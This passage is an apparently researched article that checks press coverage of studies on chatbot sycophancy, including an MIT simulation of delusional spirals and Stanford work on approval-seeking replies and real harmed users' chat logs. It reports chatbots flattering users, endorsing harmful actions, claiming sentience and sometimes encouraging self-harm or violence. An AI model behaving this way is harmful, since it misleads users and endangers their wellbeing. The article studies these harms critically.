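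But a simulated bot with no preferred answer is poor evidence for a secular agenda or any other. It would confirm a believer's faith and an atheist's doubts equally, whereas a company promoting its own worldview would need a chatbot that sometimes disagreed with people. Edwards could reply that agreeing with everyone is itself a worldview, in which truth is whatever each person already feels. Perhaps this is what he means by New Age spirituality, but the simulation has no bearing on that argument.

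The danger from a truthful bot comes from the facts it leaves out, so it is also wrong to blame "too much truth". When an impartial bot in the simulation tells users only the truth, fewer than 1 in 100 naive users become certain of the falsehood.

Edwards misuses a technical term when he explains the cause. "Recursion, the hard-to-understand process of machine self-improvement, is the culprit," he writes. In computing, recursion means that a procedure uses itself. Recursive self-improvement is a different and more specific idea, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. This does not happen in the paper's simulation, where the bot follows the same rule with the same sycophancy rate in every round. Edwards gets closer in his next sentence, where he blames "recursive agreeability" and attributes the view to unnamed researchers. If he means that an agreeable reply shapes the user's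 next message, which then draws another agreeable reply, he is describing the paper's feedback loop, which a very simple machine can sustain.

The word "recursively" does occur in the paper, in a description of how the informed user thinks. Chandra and colleagues built her reasoning up in four levels:

- Level 0 is an impartial bot, which picks facts at random without considering the user.
- Level 1 is a naive user, who interprets every reply as if it came from the level 0 bot.
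- Level 2 is a sycophantic bot, which picks whatever would most encourage the level 1 user in her stated opinion.
- Level 3 is the informed user, who interprets replies as coming from a level 2 bot and tries to work out how often it flatters.

Each level contains a model of the one below. So recursion, in the paper's sense, is part of the informed user's defense against flattery.

Edwards also retells the case of the man who spent more than 300 hours discussing mathematics with ChatGPT, and credits the New York Times with publishing it in 2025 "prior to scientific confirmation". That phrase is wrong because interviews and chat transcripts can establish what happened to a particular man, but a simulation cannot confirm it. Chandra and his co-authors offer a possible explanation for cases that reporters had already documented.

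Edwards contrasts this man with Denis Tremblay, a French user of X who also discussed original mathematical ideas with chatbots. Tremblay says he did it "with critical distance", to find out whether they would work rigorously toward the truth, and Edwards reports that Tremblay is doing fine. One good outcome is weak evidence about risk, and many simulated users also talk to a flattering bot without harm. Still, the comparison touches on whether users assume that a chatbot is impartial, which the other reports missed. Tremblay presumably did not assume this, since he set out to test his chatbots.

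### The condition missing from "perfectly rational"

Allan Brooks, the man in the New York Times story, started from a different position. *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, the version of that story published by the Indian outlet DT Next, reports that at midnight, eight hours after his first question about pi, he asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional. It replied that he was "not even remotely crazy". Brooks had been skeptical and his question was sensible, but he did not know that chatbots tend toward sycophancy, and he was asking the source he needed to check.

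The naive user in the simulation has the same blind spot in an extreme form. She reasons perfectly but assumes the bot is impartial, and the 50% result applies only to her. The Decoder wrote of "half of all simulated users" and used the word "naive" only in the caption to the paper's graphs. IBTimes UK and Edwards called the user logical or rational but did not say what she believed about the chatbot. This is the most important omission in the April coverage, because her assumption about the bot is the main reason so many of these users end up believing something false.

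The naive user gives sycophancy a probability of zero, which is a stronger assumption than ordinary trust. Bayes' rule works by multiplication, so a possibility that starts at zero stays there whatever happens. Suppose the bot always flatters her and has agreed with her 17 times in a row, which is about how long such a conversation takes on average to reach near-certainty. An impartial bot would agree with her at most 60% of the time in any round, so it would produce such a run with a probability of at most 0.6^17, or about 1 in 5,900. Most people would begin to wonder about the bot, but she concludes that the headlines have been unusually consistent because she has ruled out sycophancy.

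Now give her a correct picture of the bot. Say she knows that half of its replies are sycophantic, and she has just said that vaccines seem dangerous. (The calculations here and below follow from the paper's definitions.) The chance that the bot replies with something alarming is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if vaccines are dangerous, and

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if they are safe.

An alarming reply is therefore only 8/7 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe, so she multiplies her odds by about 1.14, while the naive user would multiply them by 1.5. If the bot contradicts her with a reassuring reply, she divides her odds by the full 1.5, because a sycophantic reply would never contradict her. She needs 35 agreeing replies in a row to become 99% sure of the falsehood, while the naive user needs 12. If she knew the bot was sycophantic 80% of the time, she would need 104, which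 is more than the conversation contains.

The paper's informed user has a harder task, since she must estimate the bot's sycophancy rate from its replies. She begins by treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Even so, there is a limit to how often she can go badly wrong. Her confidence is reliable over a large number of conversations that match her starting assumptions, with vaccines dangerous in half of them and every sycophancy rate equally common, because she correctly understands how the bot works. When she first becomes 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she is right at least 99 times for every time she is wrong. She can be right at most once in each conversation where vaccines are dangerous, so she becomes falsely certain in at most 1 in 99 of the conversations where they are safe, or about 1%.

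That is an average over all sycophancy rates, and she can do worse at particular ones, such as those between 10% and 50%, where Chandra and colleagues found a significant effect. Above 50%, her rate of catastrophic spirals declined because she could tell that the bot was flattering her. Even a bot that always flatters, which misleads half of the naive users, did not significantly raise her rate of spirals.

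The common headline claim, that even perfectly rational users *can* fall into a delusional spiral, is true of both kinds of user. It becomes misleading when a writer attaches the 50% figure to it or implies that rationality makes little difference. It would be more accurate to say that perfect reasoning gives poor protection to someone who is sure that a flattering chatbot is impartial, and much better but still incomplete protection to someone who suspects the chatbot from the start.

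The researchers could have made this easier for reporters. They used "Ideal Bayesians" without qualification in the title and left the word "naïve" out of both the title and the abstract. They are clear in the body of the paper, where they call this user "naïve" but rational in the paragraph that defines her.

The paper's "ideal" describes only how she calculates. She starts out certain that the bot is impartial, and someone could fairly say that a rational person, in the everyday sense, wouldn't. But plenty of people, like Brooks, start using a chatbot without considering that it might be telling them what they want to hear.

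Brooks eventually suspected sycophancy, as did Eugene Torres, an accountant whose chatbot had convinced him that he lived in a false universe. According to Chandra and colleagues, both men kept spiraling anyway. The simulated informed user is a poor match for them because she is suspicious from the first message, while they became suspicious only after many conversations in which they had taken the chatbot's agreement at face value.

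## How reports described the two remedies

In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, a chatbot's agreement could mislead even a perfect reasoner. They tested two remedies, first separately and then together: stopping the chatbot from making things up, and warning people that it flatters them. Most reports correctly said that neither removes the problem. They were much less reliable on how much each helps, and few readers would have learned that the warning generally works far better in this simulation than the ban on falsehoods.

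### A chatbot that states only truths

The first remedy changes only the bot's flattering replies, turning it into what Chandra and colleagues call a "factual" sycophant. This bot looks at the day's two headlines and, when it flatters, reports whichever true one best supports what the user has just said. The researchers liken it to a chatbot that looks up its answers and cites sources, but is still rewarded in training for pleasing people.

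The researchers thought it unclear in advance whether a sycophantic bot that can't invent facts could do harm, since the user sees a lot of true information over 100 rounds and the bot can't choose what the news contains. The naive user, who takes the bot to be impartial, had fewer catastrophic spirals than with a bot that invents facts. But the rate of these spirals still rose with the sycophancy rate π and was significantly above the impartial baseline even at π = 0.1.

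Vaccines are safe in the simulation, and each headline is alarming with probability 0.4. A flattering bot that says only true things can show the user an alarming headline if at least one of the two is alarming, which happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). It does so when she says vaccines are dangerous, but when she says they are safe, it shows her an alarming headline only if both are, which happens 16% of the time. An undecided user says each thing half the time, so she sees alarming news 40% of the time, as often as she would from an impartial bot. The bot's true statements mislead her only after a chance run of alarming headlines has moved her belief. If the bot always flatters, its replies begin to favor the falsehood once she is 71% sure of it. If π, the probability that the bot flatters, is below about 0.42, its replies never favor the falsehood.

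By this arithmetic, about 15% of naive users end up certain of the falsehood at π = 1, compared with 50% when the bot can invent facts. The size of that improvement depends heavily on how many headlines the bot can choose from. The researchers gave it two per round "for convenience of simulation". With five, a truthful flatterer would find something alarming 92% of the time, and about 40% of naive users would be deluded at π = 1. With dozens, a bot would hardly ever need to lie. A real chatbot has far more than two facts about vaccines to choose from, so the simulation probably overstates how well truthfulness would protect naive users.

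Batista and Griffiths ran a close human equivalent of this test in their number puzzle. The examples from their rule-confirming chatbot all obeyed the real rule, so none was false, yet few of the participants who saw them discovered the rule. However, participants whose chatbot was told to contradict their guesses did not discover it significantly more often (14.1% against 8.4%). The low rate may therefore be partly due to tailoring the examples to people's guesses at all, and not only to agreeing with them.

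### A user who expects flattery

The second remedy is to inform the user, who then knows the rule the bot follows when it flatters but not how often it flatters. Chandra and colleagues based this user on a model from the study of language, in which a listener interprets a remark by asking why a speaker would have chosen it. After each reply, she revises her estimates of how likely it is that vaccines are dangerous and how sycophantic the bot is.

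Suppose a simulated user first says that vaccines seem dangerous, and a bot that can invent facts agrees. Her average estimate of π, the probability that a reply is sycophantic, rises from 0.50 to 0.56, because a sycophantic reply would certainly agree and an impartial one might not. If the bot contradicts her instead, the estimate falls to 0.33, because only an impartial reply could do that. These adjustments add up over a long conversation, and the simulated users on average learned how sycophantic their bot was.

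Users with a very sycophantic bot learned to ignore it and stayed close to 50-50 on vaccines. They avoided the delusion but did not learn the truth, which is about the best anyone can do when their only source gives no useful information.

Her rate of catastrophic spirals was much lower than the naive user's at every value of π. With a bot that could invent facts, her rate differed clearly from the impartial baseline only for π from 0.1 to 0.5. With both remedies, her rate rose with π and was significantly above the baseline when π was 0.2 or higher.

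According to PPC Land, the vertical scale of the published graphs runs to 0.6 for naive users and only to 0.015 for informed ones. The table combines the 0.015 limit with rates for the naive user calculated from the paper's definitions.

| User | π | Bot may invent facts | Bot states only truths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0.1 | 3% | 1% |
| Naive | 0.5 | 31% | 6% |
| Naive | 0.8 | 44% | 11% |
| Naive | 1 | 50% | 15% |
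| Informed | any | at most about 1.5% | at most about 1.5% |

With 10,000 conversations per setting, even 60 spirals against 30 is a statistically significant difference, although it is a difference between 0.6% and 0.3%.

### The prosecutor and the judge

Someone who knows the bot's strategy can still be misled. Chandra and colleagues compare this person to the judge in a well-known economics example from Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). In the example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, and the judge convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The judge would acquit everyone if there were no investigation, and would convict only the 30 guilty defendants if the investigation were perfect.

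The prosecutor can do better than that. Of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and he designs an investigation that points to guilt for all 30 of them and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The law requires him to report the result honestly. The judge knows how he designed the investigation, so when it points to guilt, she works out that the defendant is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, and convicts. She convicts 60 people, half of them wrongly, without making any mistake in her reasoning.

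United Nations University's blog retold this as a judge who knows that the prosecutor is "presenting a cherry-picked case". That is slightly inaccurate, because this prosecutor chooses what to investigate but must disclose everything he finds. The blog explains well that a warned user can't simply ignore the bot because its replies still contain some real information.

The example shows that informed people can be misled, but it exaggerates how often. The three-in-seven figure is the starting odds of guilt (30 to 70) divided by the odds the judge requires (1 to 1). If she insisted on being 99% sure, she would require odds of 99 to 1, and the prosecutor could get at most 0.4% of innocent defendants convicted. His 60 convictions would fall to just over 30. The simulated user starts from even odds, and her threshold for a catastrophic spiral is also 99%, so the same division gives 1/99, or about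 1%.

### Where the 1% limit comes from

The paper does not state this limit, which earlier followed from how often the informed user is right when she becomes 99% sure. It can also be derived from the way her odds change from round to round. Take her odds on danger, meaning how much more probable the bot's replies so far would be if vaccines were dangerous than if they were safe. They start at 1. Suppose that vaccines are in fact safe and that she has just said they seem dangerous to a bot that may invent facts. On her opening assumptions an alarming reply has a 70% chance and multiplies her odds by 8/7, and a reassuring one has a 30% chance and multiplies them by 2/3. On average her odds are multiplied by

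0.7 × 8/7 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.

So on average they don't change in any round, because each reply's probability cancels the denominator of the fraction she multiplies by. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

If we follow many such conversations and freeze each one when her odds reach 99, the average is still 1. If more than 1 in 99 conversations had frozen, those alone would bring the average above 1, which is impossible. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which holds however long the game goes on, as *Bits per Spike as a Betting Game* (2026) explains. A longer conversation therefore can't raise the informed user's average risk above about 1%.

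The naive user has no such protection because she uses the wrong probabilities. She multiplies her odds by 1.5 after an alarming reply, so in the same round her odds grow on average by a factor of 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 1.25.

Since the limit is an average over all sycophancy rates, the informed user's risk at a particular rate can exceed it. *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing* (2026) gives the same warning about a similar limit, noting that the risk is most likely to exceed it when effects are small. The excess can be large. In *On Bayesian Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, Zhou and Ji (2021) describe a trial that stops as soon as a drug seems 95% likely to work. The corresponding average limit is 1 in 19, or about 5%, but for a drug with exactly zero effect, the chance of a false success reaches 39% if the researchers check 1,000 times. The excess was much smaller in the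 chatbot simulation, where the scale of the graph suggests that the highest risk at any sycophancy rate was no more than about one and a half times the average limit.

### The subheading in Asia Business Daily

The combined test produced the paper's oddest result. Asia Business Daily tried to convey it in a subheading, writing that learning about the risks of AI makes people "More Vulnerable" to flattery based on facts. The newspaper repeated the claim in the article's text, writing that better-informed test subjects "were actually more vulnerable" to such flattery.

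The paper found that, for informed users, the truthful flatterer caused more spirals than the bots that invent facts. This compares different bots talking to the same kind of user, but the newspaper presented it as a comparison of different users talking to the same bot. On that comparison, the paper found the opposite. With a truthful flatterer, informed users had fewer spirals than naive users at every value of π. At π = 1, the rates were roughly 15% for naive users and at most 1.5% for informed users. A reader who believed the subheading would conclude that it is safer not to know about sycophancy.

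Asia Business Daily also quotes the researchers as saying that fact-based flattery is better at "breaching the user's logical defenses and implanting delusions". The paper contains no such sentence. Translation may have turned a loose paraphrase into a quotation, but even the paraphrase would be inaccurate, because the simulated user reasons correctly throughout. To its credit, the article reports that warned users were misled again when the flattery was subtle, which most short reports left out.

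Chandra and colleagues suspect that truthful flattery is harder to detect, and a short calculation supports them. When a bot that can invent facts contradicts the informed user, her estimate of π drops from 0.50 to 0.33. When a truthful bot contradicts her, her estimate drops only to 0.45, because even a flatterer must contradict her if both headlines do. Agreement from the truthful bot also reveals less, raising her estimate to 0.53 instead of 0.56.

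The result probably has a second reason, which makes it less alarming. True statements are still evidence even when a flatterer picks them. If the informed user knew for certain that a truthful bot always flattered, she would learn about vaccines slightly faster than from an impartial bot, because whenever it contradicted her she would know that both headlines went against her. She would learn nothing from a bot that always invented its agreement. She therefore stays unsure with the inventing bot but forms firm beliefs with the truthful one, and a few of those will be wrong. Counting only the wrong beliefs makes the truthful bot look worse than it is.

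### How the other reports described the remedies

The Decoder described both remedies accurately. It wrote that they "significantly reduce" the risk without eliminating it, and its caption to the paper's graphs covered the combinations and called informed users "more robust overall". Its one poor choice was the term "fact-checking bots", because a fact-checker would tell the user that she was wrong, whereas the simulated bot only refrains from lying and still supports her view whenever the headlines make that possible.

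IBTimes UK wrote that with either remedy "the problem still happened a lot". This is arguable for the truthful bot, since about 6% to 10% of naive users would still become certain of the falsehood in the range of π that the paper suggests for leading chatbots (50% to 70%). It is wrong for warned users, since no more than about 1.5% of them became certain of it at any setting. The paper's abstract probably encouraged the mistake, because it describes the effect only as one that "persists" under both remedies and doesn't mention that either reduced it. Freiberger similarly listed among his key takeaways that user awareness "fails to prevent" manipulation, which is defensible only if "prevent" means eliminating the risk.

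PPC Land reported all the main results accurately, but its subheading "Informing users helps, then stops helping" is nearly the opposite of what the simulation found. As the bot becomes more sycophantic, the naive user's risk keeps rising while the informed user's begins to fall, so the warning helps most when the bot is most sycophantic. The article describes this correctly in the text below the subheading.

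### Warnings in the simulation and in real life

Chandra and colleagues use their informed user to represent awareness campaigns, including journalism, public service messages and mandatory warnings on AI products. An article about the paper is therefore a small part of the second remedy. IBTimes UK, for example, clearly warned its readers that chatbots tend to agree with them, and also reported that such warnings hardly work.

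However, the simulation can't show how well warnings work on real people. The simulated informed user knows the exact rule by which the bot flatters, suspects it from the first message, and applies her suspicion perfectly to every reply. No news story or label can provide all that. The paper cites studies in which some people noticed a chatbot's flattery and considered it valid or even desirable.

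A better test came in June with *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 2,610 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. Above the chat, they saw either no label, a notice that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", or the same warning with a sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

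The plain AI notice had no detectable effect on any outcome measured. This is relevant to PPC Land's point about European law, which since August has required chatbots to disclose that they are AI but not that they flatter. The two stronger warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and how objective they thought it was, by 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations. The warnings did not reliably change how right people thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends.

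This doesn't quite show that warnings are useless. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance to treat a label as ineffective only if the data ruled out a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations. For people's sense of being in the right, the data did not rule out a benefit of up to about 0.2 from either of the stronger warnings. The study also measured how people judged their own conduct after eight messages, not whether they developed delusions. Still, it is the best evidence here on how people respond to a warning, and it suggests that a banner helps them far less than full knowledge helps the simulated user. IBTimes UK misreported the paper, but its claim may turn out to be roughly true of real people.

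### Small rates and a billion users

Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that the remedies can in some cases bring the risk down to slightly above the impartial baseline, but argue that even a slight increase can be dangerous at scale. To support this, they quote Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. PPC Land used the quote in the same way. The Decoder used it to make a different point, that chatbots spread an old human habit of flattery to billions of people, so its readers did not learn that the researchers were talking about the risk that remains after the remedies.

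OpenAI announced in 2026 that it had passed one billion active users, CTV News reported, so the billion is no longer hypothetical. The principle is also sound, and public health officials reason the same way about rare side effects of common drugs. But the 0.1% does not come from the simulation, and multiplying the simulated rates by a billion would be meaningless, since few people use ChatGPT the way the simulated user uses her bot.

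An estimate for real users would have to start with data about them. OpenAI has said that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show signs of a possible mental health emergency such as mania, psychosis or suicidal thoughts, according to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025). ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 560,000 people. The figure covers much more than delusions, and many of those people would have been ill without a chatbot. The argument from scale depends on how many would not have been ill without one, which nobody has measured.

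The benefit of a remedy also grows with the number of people who use chatbots. If a warning protected real people even a tenth as well as it protects the simulated user, it could spare a very large number of them, which is a good reason for reporters not to dismiss it.

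## How the Stanford study in Science was joined to the story

In April 2026 many readers learned of the MIT simulation together with a Stanford study of how chatbots respond to requests for personal advice. Unlike the simulation, the Stanford study involved experiments on real people and was published in a peer-reviewed journal. But the Stanford researchers studied how people judge their own conduct in quarrels and did not measure delusions. Some reports mixed the two studies so thoroughly that a reader could easily have believed researchers had observed delusional spirals in an experiment.

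### How often chatbots take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied what they call social sycophancy, a chatbot's approval of the user's actions and self-image. This is broader than agreement with factual claims. If a user says she thinks she did something wrong and the chatbot replies that she did what was right for her, it flatters her even though it contradicts her.

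They tested 11 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen on three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each of which a Reddit user or a professional columnist had already answered.
- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask others who was in the wrong. The researchers used only posts whose author the community had found to be at fault.
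- 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

For each set, they counted the replies that clearly approved or disapproved of the user's action and calculated the share that approved. The models approved 48% more often than humans on the advice requests. They sided with the poster in 51% of the Reddit posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions. The headline figure of 49% covers the advice and Reddit prompts together, according to Stanford University (2026) in its news report on the study. The harmful statements had no human answers for comparison.

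Nearly everyone, including the researchers, phrased the result as "49% more often than humans". The 49% is almost certainly a difference in percentage points. The paper's chart shows each model's difference from the human baseline, and on the Reddit posts that baseline is 0%, so a relative increase can't be calculated. In the advice requests, humans approved of 39% of the actions. If the differences are percentage points, the models approved of about 87%, more than twice the human rate. The usual wording understates this gap, because most readers will take it to mean that chatbots approve 149 times for every 100 times people do.

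The Reddit result needs the opposite correction. Its human baseline is zero because the researchers picked posts in which the forum had blamed the poster. Any model that is lenient, or that misjudges some quarrels, will score above zero on these posts. The 51% is a good measure of how often the models excused people the forum had blamed, but it doesn't measure how much more forgiving than people they would be on a random sample of quarrels.

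The models were also fairly old by the time most people read about them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had posted a preprint of the study, under the same title, in October 2025. According to the preprint, the tests took place between March and August of that year and used versions such as Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash.

### What approval did to people

The Stanford team then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels adapted from Reddit and read one reply, which either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship on scales from 1 to 7.

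| Experiment | Participants | Conviction of being right, after approval compared with disapproval | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, reply in a warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Own quarrel, live chat | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

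The researchers also analyzed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute. Participants apologized or admitted fault in 75% of the letters written after a disapproving reply, compared with 50% after an approving one. Yet they rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and trusted their source more. In the first and third experiments, they were also 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions.

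All of these numbers come from comparing approval with disapproval. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one version of GPT-4o to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and another to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Cheng and colleagues list the lack of a neutral version as a limitation, explaining that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism. Some of the one-point difference may come from the critical chatbot making people less sure of themselves.

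The final ratings were also far from the near-certainty that counts as a catastrophic spiral in the simulation. A 1.04-point difference that amounts to 25% implies averages of about 4.2 after the critical chat and 5.2 after the flattering one, on a scale that goes up to 7. The group that had the flattering chat leaned towards thinking they had been right.

The team did not ask participants whether they had come to believe anything false about the world. According to the preprint, the team chose relatively low-stakes conflicts to spare participants distress. The Science article mentions delusions only as background, in references to harm that others had reported.

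### How two studies became one

Chandra and his co-authors made the first connection themselves in February, when they cited the Stanford preprint in writing that "AI psychosis" often involves excessive time with a chatbot and withdrawal from friends. The citation was loose, because the Stanford team had asked people whether they would use the chatbot again and whether they would make amends, and had mentioned chatbots replacing friends only as a possible future risk.

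Journalists, including Fortune's, at first covered the Science article alone. Fortune noted that none of the companies whose models the researchers had tested commented directly on the study. Journalists began to merge the two papers in their coverage in early April, after the simulation had spread on social media.

The AI Corner, the newsletter that had called the simulation a formal proof, wrote, "Then Stanford published proof it was worse than MIT modeled." The papers don't support this comparison. The MIT simulation already included a bot that flattered in every reply, and no real chatbot could be more sycophantic than that. The Stanford study also reported no figure for delusion, so it couldn't show that the harm to users was worse than MIT had modeled.

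Freiberger wrote in his Gadget Review subheading that chatbots make users "50% more confident in false beliefs". The 50% is the preprint's rounded figure for how much more often chatbots approve of users' actions than humans do. Freiberger applied it to users' beliefs instead of chatbots' replies, and took the idea of false beliefs from the simulation. Neither study found a 50% rise in anyone's confidence. He then introduced the Science article as "companion research" that confirmed the problem across the industry, although it is the published version of the preprint he had just quoted. His readers would have counted one study as two and taken the second as support for the first.

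On 7 April, Asianet Newsable presented a Stanford finding about real people as an effect of the simulated spiral. It described the simulated process, in which small doubts grow into strong and incorrect beliefs, and then wrote that "according to Stanford researchers, this cycle" makes people less likely to apologize or take responsibility. The Stanford team had found that people were less willing to apologize after one reply or one short chat, and had not observed a cycle.

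The same article contains smaller errors about each study. It says that more than 2,400 participants "shared personal conflicts" and received either flattering replies or "normal ones". Only 800 of them discussed their own conflicts, and the AI that didn't flatter them was instructed to disapprove. The article also says the simulated chatbot "always agreed", but it did so at only one of eleven settings. Asianet Newsable did mention that one paper was on a preprint server and the other in a journal, which most of the April reports on the simulation left out, and it gave the correct number of models and prompts.

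Inshorts condensed the Asianet Newsable article the same day. Its version, *Study finds ChatGPT and AI chatbots are changing the way we think* (2026), opens with "A joint MIT and Stanford study", but there was no joint study. The two papers share no authors, use different methods and came out a month apart. Asianet Newsable had written of "studies" and of two teams, but its opening paragraphs presented their findings as one, and an editor with room for about three sentences could easily have missed that there were two studies.

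### The United Nations University's "empirical confirmation"

The United Nations University blog post, the most thoughtful of the combined accounts, made a subtler mistake. It describes the papers in separate sections and assigns most outcomes correctly, with confidence in false beliefs under MIT and moral judgment under Stanford. But it introduces the Stanford study as "the empirical confirmation" that the harm is "not merely hypothetical". The preceding sentence is about the MIT paper's mechanism, so a reader will think that Stanford's experiment on people confirmed the delusional spiraling that MIT had only simulated.

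The post also mixes up the preprint and the article. It gives Science as its source but reports 50%, two experiments and 1,604 participants, all from the October preprint. The published figures are 49%, three experiments and 2,405 participants, because the researchers had added the experiment in which they labeled replies as human or AI. The outdated numbers do little harm in themselves, but the added experiment is relevant to the post's argument because it showed that people who knew they were reading an AI's reply trusted it less but were influenced just as much.

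The post also claims that the Reddit community had judged the posters' behavior "unanimously". Cheng and colleagues say in the preprint that they took each post's top comment as the community's verdict, which is a reasonable shortcut but doesn't show that the community was unanimous. The post also says that models rarely told these users bluntly that they were right, and instead absolved them in objective-sounding language. But according to the preprint, the researchers had told the models to answer the Reddit posts only with the forum's abbreviation for "at fault" or "not at fault", so the 51% is a share of blunt verdicts. Soothing language may well have been common in the models' longer replies to the other prompts.

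### From news story to recorded incident

The combined story had entered the OECD's database of AI incidents by 5 April, two days before Asianet Newsable's article. The database entry and the article both use the unusual phrase "delusion spiral", so they may draw on the same earlier news story. The entry's machine-written explanation begins by describing what "the article" involves, which suggests that the software classified a journalist's account of the research rather than the research itself. Any confusion in that account would then have passed into the database.

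The entry adds a harm neither team studied. According to its summary, the chatbots' agreement leads "in some cases" to suicides, and "Physical (death)" is listed among the types of harm. Both papers mention deaths that others had linked to chatbots, but only as reasons for doing the research, and the software seems to have treated this background as a finding.

The monitor also records that the use of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and others has directly led to "reduced conflict resolution", which it counts as a social harm. The evidence is the Stanford experiments, in which participants read prepared replies or chatted with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to take sides. Participants in the live chats were told afterwards what had been done and why. A lower questionnaire score in a study approved by an ethics board is a strange thing to log as an incident. It is good evidence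 of a risk, and the monitor has a separate category for hazards.

### The Stanford study that did examine delusions

Another Stanford paper from March 2026 would have suited these reports better. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) read real conversations between chatbots and 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had suffered psychological harm. The paper is easy to confuse with the Science study because both come largely from Stanford and deal with sycophancy, and Myra Cheng, the first author of the Science study, is a co-author. Its title also includes "Delusional Spirals", a term that MIT's paper and its press coverage had made familiar.

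Some participants volunteered through a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support organization for people emotionally harmed by chatbots. Their logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. The team drew up 28 codes, or labels, for things such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient. They had a Gemini model apply the codes to every message and checked a sample of 560 by hand. The model's coding matched that of the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time.

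The main results describe both sides of the conversations:

- Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages.
- Chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of theirs, and told users that their ideas had grand significance in 37.5%.
- Chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages (the paper's introduction says more than 80%).
- After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, conversations went on more than twice as long as after other messages.

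The researchers also checked by hand every message that the software had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 messages expressing suicidal thoughts and 82 about violence towards others. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in 9.9%. In the violent cases, they encouraged the user a third of the time according to most of the paper, but 17% of the time according to one passage.

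These are real delusions, which neither the simulation nor the Science study recorded. But the researchers had dropped any logs that showed no sign of delusion and had no comparison group of ordinary users. The paper therefore can't show that sycophancy caused the delusions, or even that chatbots flattered these people more than they flatter other users. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is not representative. They mention the simulation research in a single sentence, as work on how sycophancy "might" lead to delusional beliefs.

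News reports of the chat-log study were fairly clear about who was in it. Dupré's headline for Futurism specified "Delusional Users", although it also described a "Huge Study", which was true only of the number of messages. In April, Stanford University (2026) mentioned the 19 conversations near the top of a news report, though these were collections of conversations from 19 people.

The logs also suggest that the simulation leaves out much of what happens in such cases. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and all formed a friendly or romantic attachment to it. A chatbot that declares its love or says it has awakened may keep a user engaged in ways that have little to do with which evidence it selects.

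### The other MIT simulation

A second MIT preprint was in the news the same week. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) also used simulated users to study psychosis, among other harms. They work at the MIT Media Lab and had posted their paper in November, three months before Chandra and his co-authors posted theirs. In *The Chatbot-Delusion Crisis*, an article for The Atlantic, Wong described the Media Lab paper as an attempt to map how mental-health breakdowns involving AI might unfold. The news site The Cool Down reported on it on 2 April 2026, the day several outlets covered the other MIT paper, so a reader who saw "MIT", "simulation" and "psychosis" in a report that day could not be sure which paper it was about.

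The Media Lab team did test real language models. They began with 18 documented cases, three for each of six conditions: addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis and suicide. GPT-5 generated 120 variations of each case, with users of different ages, sexes and incomes, for a total of 2,160 scenarios. It also wrote the users' messages, which grew more alarming in stages based on clinical descriptions of how each condition develops. The team sent these messages to four models and had another model, GPT-5-mini, judge whether each reply made harm more or less likely.

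The conversations contained 157,054 exchanges. Excluding the opening small talk, the judge rated 53% of replies as improving the situation, 10% as neutral and 37% as making it worse. Results varied widely between models. On average, 86.7% of GPT-5's replies were helpful, compared with 25.8% for Euryale, a model people use mainly for role-play. GPT-5 may have had an advantage because it wrote the scenarios and a smaller model from the same company judged the replies.

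The most important difference from the other MIT paper is in the users, whose messages GPT-5 had all written in advance. A user in crisis therefore got worse as scripted, whether the chatbot calmed her or encouraged her. The 37% figure measures bad replies, not how many users the chatbots harmed. The scripts also left out the feedback loop that Chandra and his co-authors set out to study.

| Study | What the researchers examined | What they measured | Delusions |
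|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues | Simulated users and simulated bots, 10,000 conversations per setting | Rate at which users become 99% sure of a falsehood | A number in a model |
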